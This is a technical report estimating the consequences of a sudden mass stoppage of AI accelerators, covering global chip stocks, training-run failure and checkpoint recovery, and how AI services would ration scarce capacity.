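# Consequences of a sudden loss of a large share of global AI accelerator capacity

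## What AI accelerators do, who holds them, and how many could stop at once

AI accelerators are chips designed for the calculations in artificial intelligence (AI) models. Companies use them to train and run these models, so chatbots, coding agents, image generators and many of the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see depend on them. This report covers what would happen if a large share of the world's accelerators stopped or slowed sharply at the same time by accident.

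In this report, "mass throttling" means many accelerators slowing or stopping at the same time from a common cause. Nobody has observed such an event, and the AI outages of 3 September 2026 fell far short of it. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from measurements of how training clusters fail, records of smaller outages, studies of people who temporarily lost access to AI, surveys of who relies on it, the history of other mass computer failures, and economic models. Each covers part of the problem, under conditions milder than, or different from, a worldwide stoppage. How bad mass throttling could get depends first on how many accelerators there are, who has them, and how many a single fault could reach.

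### Training and inference

A modern AI model is a large set of numbers, called weights. Using the model means multiplying those weights with whatever a person has typed or uploaded. An ordinary processor is good at long chains of varied instructions, while an accelerator does enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as the leading examples.

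Training is the search for good weights. Engineers spread one job over thousands of accelerators, which repeatedly run training examples through the model and adjust the weights slightly to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months, and the largest projects need tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of chips.

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes two stages. During prefill, the accelerators process the whole request at once, and the limit is usually how fast they can calculate. During decoding, they produce the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Each token requires reading the model's weights from memory again, so the limit is usually how fast the chips can move data. Operators therefore process many requests together so that they share each pass through the weights. In theory, a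 rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips running a trillion-weight model reaches its best throughput with roughly 870 requests in progress, if each is about 8,000 tokens long. The failure of one such rack can therefore interrupt hundreds of people.

When inference stops, users notice within seconds, whereas a stopped training job delays a future model and users notice nothing that day. The same accelerators can often do either kind of work, so an owner who loses part of a fleet may be able to move some of the remaining accelerators from training to inference.

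### The world's stock

Nearly all public figures on the number of accelerators are estimates from Epoch AI. Chip companies do not consistently publish their sales, so Epoch AI infers them from revenue, prices, company statements and analysts' reports. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% confidence intervals for individual chips and quarters have an upper bound about twice the lower bound.

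Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents rather than number of chips, because a new chip can do many times the work of an old one. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that companies used most in 2023 and 2024. To convert other chips, Epoch divides the peak number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures are based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ. "AI compute" below means total capacity in H100-equivalents.

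By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because racks take weeks or months to install. About 16 million were running if the lag between sale and use is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two.

Those numbers are a year old, and the stock roughly tripled during 2025. Growth since then looks somewhat slower. Epoch AI finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, about 13 million of that was new. Sales 2.5 times as high in 2026 would add some 33 million, for a total a little above 50 million by the end of the year. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* separately puts the growth of compute capacity at 2.6-fold, which would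 bring the total to 52 million. With a one-quarter lag, about 40 million H100-equivalents would be running in December 2026. This is an extrapolation and could easily be off by a quarter either way.

The split by designer matters most for a fault that many chips share, because chips from one designer have parts and code in common. The totals below are summed from the quarterly sales data behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

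| Designer | H100-equivalents sold, 2022 to late 2025 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 11.4 million | 63% |
| Google | 3.1 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 1.9 million | 10% |
| AMD | 1.0 million | 6% |
| Huawei | 0.7 million | 4% |

The total, about 18 million, leaves out part of the last quarter of 2025, when Nvidia was selling large numbers of its newest chips. With fuller data, Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share above 66%. That share may have fallen since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

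Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips. Of the compute sold since 2022, 72% has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, regardless of who owns it.

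The companies best known for AI mostly rent their accelerators. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide for all but SpaceXAI. Together, the five had about 38% of the 16 million H100-equivalents then running, and OpenAI alone had about 11%. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research, including training.

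Most accelerators were therefore used for other work. Some ran open-weight models, which anyone can download, or served the many customers of cloud companies. A large amount of capacity went to recommender systems, which order feeds and pick advertisements, so a mass stoppage would also affect people who have never used a chatbot. Outside estimates for mid-2025 put these systems at about half of Meta's AI compute.

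If every Nvidia chip stopped working, companies would lose very different shares of their capacity. Google would keep about four-fifths, since its own TPUs made up almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic would keep a good part, since it had around half a million H100-equivalents of Amazon's Trainium chips at one site in Indiana and also rented TPUs. OpenAI could have lost nearly everything at the end of 2025, since Epoch AI models its entire fleet as Nvidia chips. Capacity from the cloud contracts it signed with Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026 may since have reduced that potential loss.

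### How one update could stop every chip of a design

Today's accelerators come from several designers and sit in many companies' buildings, so it is hard to picture a single accident stopping most of them. Such an accident would be easier if chips enforced rules on AI development, as some researchers propose. Governments or treaty partners may want proof that AI developers keep to agreed limits, for instance on the size of a training run, and these researchers would build the checking into the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a design in which a "guarantee processor" checks the accelerator's work against a set of rules and can block work that breaks them. A secure enclosure protects both chips from tampering. Because AI changes quickly, the rules can be updated, and the processor installs a new version if enough of the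 parties named in advance have signed it. The signatures prove who approved an update but not that it works, so even a version signed by every party could contain a mistake, such as a limit in the wrong unit or a faulty clock check. If it did, every chip of that design, including any spares, would install the same code, misread ordinary work as a violation, and block it.

These chips are proposals that nobody has deployed at scale, and people disagree about whether their benefits would justify this risk. Petrie and Aarne are aware of the hazard and list rare false alarms and undiminished reliability among their design goals. They estimate that chips with the new hardware built in would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace ordinary ones in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work. Design would take one to four of those years, and the rest would be spent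 waiting for older chips to fall out of use.

Exposure could grow faster than that once shipments begin. When the stock grows 2.6-fold in a year, chips less than a year old make up about 62% of it. If Nvidia put updatable rules into everything it sold and kept its share of the market, roughly 37% of the world's AI compute would carry them after one year and about half after two. A version in firmware, the low-level code that runs a device, could spread even sooner. Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to modify the firmware on existing accelerators so that they need occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator to keep running. A failure at the office that issues the authorisations would then be enough to stop them, even without a bad update.

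### Five variables and a reference case

A stoppage of a large share of accelerators could be anything from an outage of a few hours to a lasting loss of equipment. These cases differ in the share of compute affected, how severe the slowdown is, how long it lasts, how much warning there is, and whether the chips recover without physical work.

The share of global capacity lost equals the share of compute affected multiplied by the fraction of its speed that it loses. If 60% of compute drops to half speed, the world loses 30% of its capacity; if the same 60% stops, it loses 60%. A limit on calculation would mostly lengthen the wait before an answer begins, because prefill, the stage when a model processes the prompt, depends on calculation. A limit on memory traffic would instead make the answer itself come out slowly.

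Much of the work that an outage interrupts can wait a few hours with little harm, but the harm grows with each day of delay.

Advance warning gives operators time to save training runs, move important customers to unaffected chips and tell users to prepare. Operators get some warning when an authorisation has a known expiry date, provided someone is watching the date, but none when a faulty update takes effect on installation.

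Recovery has the widest range of outcomes. In the easiest case, engineers send a corrected update and the chips restart. But many devices block older firmware versions to stop attackers from bringing back old flaws, so engineers could not simply reinstall last week's version on them. They would have to write a new version and get it signed, and the stopped chips would have to be in a state to receive it. In the worst case, the chips never restart. Petrie and Aarne's stricter design permanently disables an accelerator when it detects tampering, so a false detection across a whole fleet would destroy the fleet. Losing 60% of the compute running at the end of 2025 would have meant losing 9.6 million H100-equivalents, at a time when the whole industry was selling about 4 million a quarter. Replacing them would have taken about seven months of world production, with nothing left over for growth,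 plus installation time.

The worked examples in later sections share one reference case, in which 60 per cent of the world's AI compute stops completely, at once and without warning, and comes back undamaged after 4 hours, 3 days or 30 days. Four hours represents a mistake that engineers catch and correct quickly, 3 days a fix that needs new code and new signatures, and 30 days a fix that needs technicians to visit the machines.

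The 60% figure is Nvidia's share, rounded down, and represents how much capacity could be lost to a fault common to the largest designer's chips. It may well be too high, because Nvidia's chips span several generations and a bad update might affect only one. The largest group at the end of 2025, the GB200 and GB300, accounted for roughly 40% of world supply. The figure could also be too low. Petrie and Aarne want their system to be open source and to work with different types of accelerator. If several designers adopted the same rule-checking code, one mistake could affect all their chips and stop well over 60% of capacity. The reference case is best read as a severe but limited accident, and the sales data can't be used to estimate how likely it is.

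With about 40 million H100-equivalents running, 60% is 24 million, more than the industry had sold in total by the end of 2025.

| Duration | Computing lost (H100-equivalent hours) | Share of a year's world capacity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 hours | about 100 million | 0.03% |
| 3 days | about 1.7 billion | 0.5% |
| 30 days | about 17 billion | 4.9% |

The losses look small when measured over a year, and even a 30-day outage would remove less than a twentieth of annual capacity. The surviving 16 million H100-equivalents would be about what the world was running on at the end of 2025, but they would have to meet the demand of late 2026. Use has grown much faster than the stock of chips, with the number of tokens that AI providers process rising about tenfold a year. Much of the surviving hardware would also belong to companies other than the ones whose customers had lost service.

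## What would happen to training runs: measurements of failure and checkpoint recovery

Losing some of its chips can reduce a training run's output by far more than the share lost, because the chips work in lockstep and all wait for the slowest. Engineers have plenty of experience with single chips breaking, which happens about three times an hour in the largest runs, but very little with thousands failing together. Many of their usual remedies require most of the cluster to be working.

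### Why one slow chip holds back the whole job

Most large runs use synchronous training, which proceeds in steps. The operator keeps several copies of the model, each spread over a group of chips. In each step, every group gets its own batch of training examples and calculates the gradients, which are the changes to each weight that would reduce the model's errors on that batch. The groups exchange gradients, add them up and all apply the same combined change, so the copies are identical again before the next step starts. A step takes around 20 seconds on a Meta cluster of about 100,000 chips (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*).

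No group can finish a step until the gradients from all the others have arrived. The chips within a group also wait for each other, because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. Engineers give different layers to different chips, which pass results along in sequence, and often split single layers across several chips. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang et al., 2025) describes how a delay spreads. A slow chip holds up the others working on its layer, they hold up their copy of the model, and that copy holds up all the others.

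If a faulty rule throttled a random 1% of the world's accelerators, a job on a single chip would have a 99% chance of avoiding the throttled chips, and a job on 100 chips would have a 37% chance. A job on 10,000 chips would have a chance of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ and would contain about 100 throttled chips. If those ran at half speed and computation limited the job's speed, the whole job would run at about half speed. It would lose the work of 5,000 chips, even though the throttling itself removed only 50 chips' worth of capacity from the job.

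Random selection is close to the worst case for a given number of throttled chips. A real fault would more likely affect chips of a particular design or firmware version, and operators tend to build each job from identical chips, as ByteDance's scheduler does. Some jobs would then run entirely on affected chips, while others would have none.

Heat already causes this kind of slowdown on a small scale. *Guard* (Liu, Patni et al., 2026) describes Amazon training clusters where chips automatically slow down when they get too hot. As one chip warmed from 50°C to 77°C, its clock speed fell by more than a quarter, from 1.93 to 1.38 GHz. Machines with such problems often pass the standard health checks, which mostly test whether a chip works, not how fast it runs over long periods. *Lit Silicon* (2025) points out that the faster chips use extra power only to wait for the slow ones.

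An operator might take some time to suspect the chips, because training jobs often run slowly for other reasons. Lin and colleagues studied 3,079 large jobs at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, by simulating how fast each would have run if every chip had kept pace. They found that 42.5% of the jobs were at least 10% slower than that. Faulty hardware explained few of these cases. More often, engineers had divided the work unevenly between chips, or the software had paused to clear its memory. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, traced one slow run to a diagnostic tool that had accidentally slowed the chips by removing the setting that fixed their clock speed.

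### What a checkpoint holds and where the copies are

When a chip stops completely, the job normally stops too, and engineers restart it from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run's state. To continue exactly where the run left off, they need more than the weights. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 bytes per weight in a common set-up. Two bytes hold the weight in the form the chips calculate with. The other 12 hold a more precise version of the weight and two running averages, which the training software uses to set the size of the weight's next change. For a model with 405 billion weights, the total is about 5.7 terabytes. The checkpoint also records the run's position in the training data, so that the restarted run doesn't skip or repeat examples.

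Operators can keep these copies in three places, each of which protects against different failures. The table follows Han and colleagues, whose system uses all three.

| Where the copy is | Program crashes | One machine fails | A rack loses power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main memory of the same machine | survives | lost | lost |
| Main memory of a neighbouring machine | survives | survives | lost, if the neighbour is in the same rack |
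| Remote durable storage | survives | survives | survives |

Copying a checkpoint to the memory of a neighbouring machine (a server that usually holds eight accelerators) is much faster than writing it to remote storage, so operators can do it more often. Han and colleagues pick a neighbour in the same rack, because copying between racks is slower and whole racks rarely fail. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* proposes keeping copies in the accelerators' own memory.

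*FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports separate times for the stages of a restart. First, the software has to detect the failure. Chips waiting for a failed chip often get no error message, and by default the standard communication software waits ten minutes before timing out. The operator then finds replacement machines and installs the training software on them, which takes minutes. Next, all the chips reconnect to each other, which took up to 1,000 seconds in an earlier run on 2,048 chips. Finally, the machines fetch and load the checkpoint and repeat the training steps that followed it.

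Meta has cut most of these times. Salpekar and colleagues report that their own communication software reconnects 16,000 chips in 17 seconds and 98,000 in about 200 seconds. Keeping spare machines ready saves up to five minutes of searching for replacements. The first step after a restart often takes several minutes because the software has to prepare data and compile code. The whole restart takes up to ten minutes.

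### How often to save

Saving often costs time but leaves less work to redo after a failure. Epoch AI expresses the share of time lost as

L(t) = c/t + gλt/2

where t is the time between checkpoints, c is the time each save takes away from training, g is the number of chips, and λ is the rate at which a single chip fails. The first term is the cost of saving. If each save costs 5 seconds and there is one every 10 minutes, the run loses 0.8% of its time. The second term is the cost of repeating work. Among g chips there are gλ failures per hour, and since a failure can come at any moment between two saves, it destroys t/2 of work on average.

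To find the best interval, set the slope of L to zero:

−c/t² + gλ/2 = 0, which gives t = √(2c/gλ).

Putting this back into the formula gives a minimum loss of √(2cgλ). Quadrupling the number of chips therefore doubles the loss, if saving takes the same time. For Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,384 chips, Epoch AI assumes that each chip fails once in 50,000 hours and that each save takes 2.5 seconds. Some chip then fails about every three hours, the best interval between saves is about 4 minutes, and the run loses 2.1% of its time.

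The formula leaves out the time it takes to restart, which can be the larger loss. Zhao and colleagues include it and find that a run that fails every three hours and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a common interval at the time, loses 19% of its potential work even if saving takes no time.

The same formula gives long intervals between saves when failures are rare. Suppose copies in memory take care of ordinary failures, so that the operator needs the durable copy only about once a year, and a durable save takes 10 seconds. With one failure a year in place of gλ, the best interval is about 7 hours. Saving that rarely would minimise the average loss, but the operator would have to redo 3.5 hours of work after a typical mass stoppage and up to 7 hours at worst. Better protection against everyday failures can thus make it sensible to save to durable storage less often. Epoch AI concludes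 that fast storage is no longer critical for recovery, although it also says that disasters affecting a whole site require remote copies.

### What large runs have achieved

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 466 stops during 54 days of a training run on up to 16,384 H100 chips. Engineers had planned 47 of them, for example to update firmware. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and about 78% of these came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Software handled nearly all the unexpected stops, and staff had to intervene substantially only three times. Effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on training that did not have to be repeated, stayed above 90%.

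ByteDance has since done better on a smaller cluster. Wan and colleagues report that its ByteRobust system reached up to 97% effective training time in a three-month run on 9,600 chips. The system checks the machines every few seconds and removes suspect ones without waiting for a full diagnosis. Sometimes it removes a whole group of eight machines when only one or two are faulty, because leaving the cluster idle would waste more computing time than losing a few healthy machines. Replacements stand by with the software already installed. At every step, the system copies each machine's training state to the memory of machines outside the group it might be removed with, which slows training by less than 0.9%. ByteDance assumes that machines fail independently and keeps enough spares to cover 99% of cases, which means four spares for 1,024 machines.

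Failures get much harder to manage at 100,000 chips. Salpekar and colleagues report 95% to 97% effective training time on about 32,000 chips, but they expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000. If all the chips then spend 10 minutes restarting, only 8 of every 18 minutes (44%) are left for training.

Meta's approach was to keep the rest of the cluster training when part of it failed. In a test on 98,000 chips, engineers ran 12 copies of a model, each on 8,192 chips, and killed one. The other 11 continued without it. When the failed copy restarted, it fetched the current state from a healthy copy while the others trained the next step, and it contributed a gradient of zero to that step. Summing the gradients then left all 12 copies in the same state. Salpekar and colleagues assume that in each 18-minute cycle, a failure stops the whole cluster for 3 minutes, after which it runs with 11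 copies for 7 minutes and with all 12 for 8. The cluster would then do (8 + 7 × 11/12)/18, or 80%, of the training it would do without failures.

This 80% is calculated from one short test, but the stoppages in that test were longer than the calculation assumes. Training stopped for about 3 minutes when the copy died and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined. The same calculation with those times gives about 72%, which would still be a large improvement on 44%. Most of the difference between 72% and 80% comes from two 45-second delays, one caused by a bug and the other by a feature that smooths the cluster's power use. Engineers had found fixes for both but had not yet repeated the test at full scale.

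### Whether these results carry over to a mass stoppage

All these methods need other machines to stay healthy when one breaks, either to hold copies of its state or to carry on without it. Wan and colleagues say they planned for independent failures because they consider simultaneous ones extremely rare. That assumption is reasonable for worn-out parts, but a faulty update could hit every machine in the cluster at once.

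Extra copies in memory would add very little protection if the machines holding them all stopped at once. Epoch AI calculates that a 60-day run on 1,000 chips with two copies of everything would lose both copies of some part about once in 533 runs. With three copies, it would lose all three once in 2.3 billion runs. Epoch AI gets these numbers by multiplying the chance of one machine failing by the chance of the next one failing, which is valid only if the failures are unrelated. If one update stops all three machines, the chance of losing three copies is about the same as the chance of losing one. *All is Not Lost* (2025) describes a small version of this problem, in which every machine holding the same part of a model fails at once and the replacement has to start from older weights in storage.

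The copies might survive, though, depending on what stops. A rule on an accelerator would block the accelerator but probably leave its server running. Copies in the server's main memory would then stay intact, and staff could write them to durable storage before trying any repair. Copies in the accelerator's own memory might be out of reach. Rebooting the servers to install a correction would erase both, which could destroy the most recent copy of the run. ByteRobust also saves copies to the servers' local disks, and those should survive a reboot.

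In a small-scale test, Han and colleagues simulated a power cut to all four machines of a 16-chip cluster, then rebooted them and recovered from remote storage. Loading the checkpoint and redoing the lost steps took 24 to 26 seconds for models with 20 billion weights, compared with 9 to 10 seconds after a program crash. So training can recover after every machine loses the contents of its memory. These times exclude the reboot, and no other jobs were competing for the cluster's storage.

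Competition for storage could slow recovery considerably after a mass stoppage. Meta's storage for Llama 3 could sustain 2 terabytes per second, enough to read 5.7 terabytes in about 3 seconds. Loading takes longer in practice because many chips need the same data, and Epoch AI's rough estimate is 5 minutes. A mass stoppage wouldn't necessarily lengthen the reload for a single large job, since in synchronous training all its chips reload after any failure anyway. But if ten jobs of that size shared the same storage and restarted together, they would need about 50 minutes, not counting the AI services that would also be loading their models.

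Storage may also run well below its rated speed. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses logs from a cluster of 504 chips in South Korea. When jobs restarted there, the machines read data at an average of 21.5% of the storage system's maximum speed. A storage bottleneck appeared when engineers used 60 machines, although tests on two to four machines had not shown it. A similar bottleneck could well appear the first time a company restarts all its clusters on the same day.

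Some chips would probably not restart. None of these studies measured how many fail when a whole cluster restarts, but even a low failure rate could exceed the supply of spare machines. If one in 1,000 chips failed in a cluster of 100,000, about 100 of its 12,500 machines would need replacing. An operator that kept spares in the same proportion as ByteDance could replace at most 49. It would have to take the rest from other jobs, which might also be short of machines, or rearrange the run to use fewer chips.

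Restarts also fail for other reasons. In Lablup's logs, only four of 12 series of automatic restart attempts succeeded, and manual restarts succeeded 12.5% of the time. The median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic recovery and 3.3 hours without it. These are small samples from a cluster with new hardware, and Meta and ByteDance clearly do much better, but a worldwide stoppage would also affect many operators whose situation is closer to Lablup's.

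Diagnosis might also go wrong at first. To find faulty machines in a job that hangs or slows down, ByteRobust groups the machines by what their programs are doing and treats the largest group as healthy. If a bad update slowed most of the machines, the system might remove the healthy ones as outliers. If every machine stopped in the same way, it would find no outliers. Its other remedies, restarting the job and undoing recent changes to the training code, would not correct a rule inside the chips. Staff would presumably work out the common cause once they heard that other clusters were down too.

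A partial slowdown could go unnoticed for longer. Meta's fault-tolerant system treats a copy of the model as failed after 60 seconds without a response. Chips running at half speed would stretch a 20-second step to about 40 seconds, so the other copies would keep waiting. Meta has a separate tool that finds slow chips by checking which ones join each exchange last. It should work well when a few chips are slow, but with thousands of slow chips it would produce a very long list of possible causes.

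A faulty hardware update could also cause such a loss, and a similar fault has already occurred on a smaller scale. Salpekar and colleagues report that a firmware bug left some of the storage drives in their 32,000-chip cluster unable to write data. The drives failed gradually, and automatic checks could remove the affected servers as they appeared. If the bug had affected all the drives at once, no healthy servers would have been left as replacements.

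### What a halted run would cost

A hypothetical training run on 100,000 chips costs $240,000 an hour if each chip-hour is valued at $2.40. The run stops for 3 days, 15 minutes after its last durable checkpoint, and takes an hour to restart once the chips work again.

- Idle time: 72 hours × $240,000 = $17.28 million
- Restarting: 1 hour × $240,000 = $240,000
- Redone work: 0.25 hours × $240,000 = $60,000

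The total is about $17.6 million, and the redone work is only 0.3% of it. Fifteen minutes is a realistic age for the latest checkpoint in a well-run cluster. Meta writes a durable checkpoint every 100 steps, or roughly every 33 minutes, so its latest one is about 17 minutes old on average. The hour for restarting is more of a guess. It is six times what Meta needs after an ordinary failure, to allow for slow storage and failed attempts. If restarting took 3.3 hours, as manual recovery did in Lablup's cluster, the total would rise by about $550,000.

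The age of the checkpoint matters more if the operator rarely saves one. The next table uses the same one-hour restart and the reference case's three durations.

| Age of last durable checkpoint | Cost of redone work | Total, 4-hour halt | Total, 3-day halt | Total, 30-day halt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | $0.06 million | $1.3 million | $17.6 million | $173.1 million |
| 33 minutes | $0.13 million | $1.3 million | $17.7 million | $173.2 million |
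| 7 hours | $1.7 million | $2.9 million | $19.2 million | $174.7 million |
| 24 hours | $5.8 million | $7.0 million | $23.3 million | $178.8 million |
| 7 days | $40.3 million | $41.5 million | $57.8 million | $213.4 million |

Repeating lost work costs more than idle time when the time since the last checkpoint exceeds the length of the halt. Checkpoint practices therefore matter most for short stoppages and hardly at all for a month-long one. In the extreme case, a run would have no usable durable copy, and repeating 60 days of work would cost $346 million. This seems unlikely at a company that writes to remote storage as often as Meta does, but it could happen if the copies turned out to be damaged or the storage failed in the same accident.

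A slowdown can be expensive even if no completed work is lost. If 1% of the chips in this run dropped to half speed for 3 days and nobody found them, the run would fall up to 36 hours behind, at a cost of up to $8.6 million. The calculations the slow chips failed to do would be worth only $86,400. Removing those chips would help, but 1,000 randomly placed chips would be spread over about 970 machines, so the operator would have to give up nearly 8% of the cluster or find a way to use machines with one chip missing.

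These amounts value chip time at a rental price. A company that owns its chips wouldn't be billed $17.6 million, and one that rents them might get some of the money back from its supplier. The amounts also exclude what it might be worth to release a model three days earlier.

In the 3-day example, the company loses 7.2 million chip-hours to idle time and another 125,000 to restarting and repeating work. The model's weights, training data and code survive, so a run planned for 90 days finishes after about 93. The delay would grow if the company used the recovered chips to serve customers first. Developers with unaffected chips could keep training in the meantime.

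If the chips never restarted, a durable checkpoint would still preserve the run's progress, and the company could continue once it had replacement chips.

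## How AI services fail when capacity disappears: calculations and outage records

Operators can pause a training run until its chips come back, but the harm from interrupting an AI service depends on how much user demand the surviving chips can meet. In the reference case, they could meet anywhere from about half to nearly all of it, depending mainly on how many training chips operators can switch to serving. Overload and automatic retries could reduce that share to well below half.

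### How much demand the surviving chips could meet

In this example, the world has 100 units of AI compute, of which 60 answer requests and 40 do training and research. The chips that answer requests run at 70% load, so demand is 60 × 0.7 = 42 units. These proportions are assumptions, although the 60/40 split is not far from OpenAI's roughly even split in 2025.

If 60% of each group stops, 24 serving units still work and can meet at most 24/42, or 57%, of demand. If operators switched the 16 remaining training units to serving, they would have 40 serving units and could meet 95% of demand.

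The same calculation works for other losses. If a fraction L of all chips stops, and the serving chips were running at load ρ, the surviving serving chips can meet this share of demand:

(1 − L)/ρ

The number of serving chips cancels out. If every surviving training chip switches to serving, the share rises to (1 − L)/(sρ), where s is the fraction of compute that was serving before the accident. A result above 1 means no shortage. At 70% load, the world could lose 30% of its chips without a shortage even if no training chips switched. Full switching would raise that limit to 58%, slightly below the loss in the reference case.

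The result depends heavily on how busy the chips were beforehand. The next table keeps the 60% loss and varies the load.

| Load before the accident | Demand met without switching | Demand met if all surviving training chips switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 70% | 57% | 95% |
| 90% | 44% | 74% |

Load also changes over the day, so an accident that caused little trouble at night could cause a severe shortage the next morning.

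These are global averages, and hardly any company would match them. With the loads assumed here, a company that kept four-fifths of its chips, as Google would if every Nvidia chip stopped, would have 48 serving units for 42 units of demand, and its own users might notice little. A company of the same size with only Nvidia chips could serve nobody. If all its users turned to the first company, demand there would double to 84 units, and its 48 serving units could meet only 57% of it, the same as the global share.

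### What stands in the way of switching

Operators could probably use some of the surviving training chips within hours and others not at all. One obstacle is that engineers tailor a model's serving software to a particular family of chips. A company that has served its model only on Nvidia hardware would have to rewrite and test parts of that software before it could use Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

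Even chips from one designer aren't fully interchangeable. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, to two other sites more than 10 miles away. Data took too long to travel between them, the network equipment was ageing, and the building held several generations of Nvidia chips. Such problems matter less for serving models than for training them, because each rack can answer requests by itself. Anthropic was able to use the site, which it rents for $1.25 billion a month.

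The surviving chips also need the model's weights. A trillion weights at one byte each make a terabyte, which takes about 80 seconds to send at 100 gigabits per second. Getting permission to copy them is harder, because the weights are among an AI company's most valuable secrets. The company would hesitate to load them onto machines run by an unfamiliar operator without first checking who could read them.

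Contracts and commercial interests can block a switch that would be technically easy. A company that has rented a cluster for months has no obligation to hand it to a competitor in trouble, and it may be short of chips itself. Chips that rank social media feeds may be able to run a chatbot, but their owner would lose advertising revenue by lending them out.

Finally, switching takes time and people. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines 156 incidents in a Microsoft system that serves AI models. Engineers resolved 15 of them by adding capacity, which they had to do manually each time. When machines failed, Microsoft could move only as much work to healthy ones as its spare accelerators could handle. A 4-hour stoppage would probably end before operators converted many training chips. In 3 days a company could plausibly convert most of its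 own compatible chips, and in 30 days it might adapt its software to unfamiliar ones.

### Queues and retries

The surviving chips can serve 57% of demand only by all running at full load, which no operator would want because requests arrive in bursts. Each burst leaves a queue, which the chips can clear only with the capacity left over from the steady flow of requests. That spare capacity is 30% of the total at 70% load but only 5% at 95% load, so the same queue takes six times as long to clear, and the next burst often arrives before it has cleared.

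In the simplest textbook model, with a single server and random arrivals, the average time to get an answer is

T = S/(1 − ρ)

where S is the time a request takes when there is no queue. T is 3.3 times S at 70% load, 10 times at 90%, 20 times at 95% and 100 times at 99%. A large AI service pools many chips, each of which processes many requests at once, so its delays stay small up to a higher load than this formula suggests and then rise more abruptly. If operators held the load at 90% to keep waiting times bearable, the surviving chips in the reference case would meet 51% of demand without switching and 86% with it.

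The queue keeps growing while load is above 100%. With 42 units of demand and 24 of capacity, each hour of the stoppage leaves 18 unit-hours of work undone. When all 60 serving units return, they have 18 units to spare after meeting new demand, so the backlog takes as long to clear as the stoppage lasted. A 3-day stoppage would mean 3 more days of full load. This assumes that every request stays in the queue. Most people would give up on a chatbot much sooner, but companies that use AI to process their invoices would still want them processed.

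Automatic retries make outages worse. A program that gets an error from an AI service usually sends the same request again. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) ran 100 AI agents at once against a simulated provider that produced a brief error. All 100 agents retried after the same fixed interval, so they exceeded the provider's rate limit together on every attempt. A quarter of the requests failed permanently. Providers may also charge for answers that break off partway, so each round of retries can cost money without producing a complete answer.

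Pandey and Singh recommend longer waits after each failure, with a random delay added so that programs don't all retry together. They also recommend that the software that passes requests to a provider pause when most requests are failing. These measures work well for a momentary fault. In a shortage that lasts for days, they would limit the waste, but some users would still go without service.

Retries could waste much of the remaining capacity. Suppose that in the reference case, with 24 units of capacity for 42 units of demand, programs send each request up to four times and every attempt has the same chance of success. If the service can refuse an attempt without using any capacity, it receives about three attempts per request, about 19% of attempts succeed, and it still completes 57% of requests. But if each failed attempt uses a tenth of the work of a full answer, for example because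 the chips have started on a request that then times out, failures use 60% of the capacity. The service then completes only 23% of requests, compared with 52% if nobody retried.

OpenAI had a similar failure that did not depend on losing any accelerators. OpenAI (2026) reports that on 2 June 2026 a configuration change made one of its internal services connect repeatedly to a shared system, using up capacity that other services needed. The system that counts customers' requests was among those affected, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then refused valid requests as though the customers had exceeded their limits. The problem lasted about two and a quarter hours.

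### How providers ration

When a provider can't serve everyone, it can refuse requests, slow down heavy users, serve some customers first or answer with a smaller model. Microsoft has done most of these on a small scale. Ranganathan and colleagues describe bursts of image and reasoning requests that overloaded the chips. Engineers capped the amount of queued work, limited how much each customer could send, and rejected requests with unusually demanding settings. They also gave high-priority customers separate capacity. Timeouts and refusals fell after the caps because the chips no longer spent time on requests that would fail anyway.

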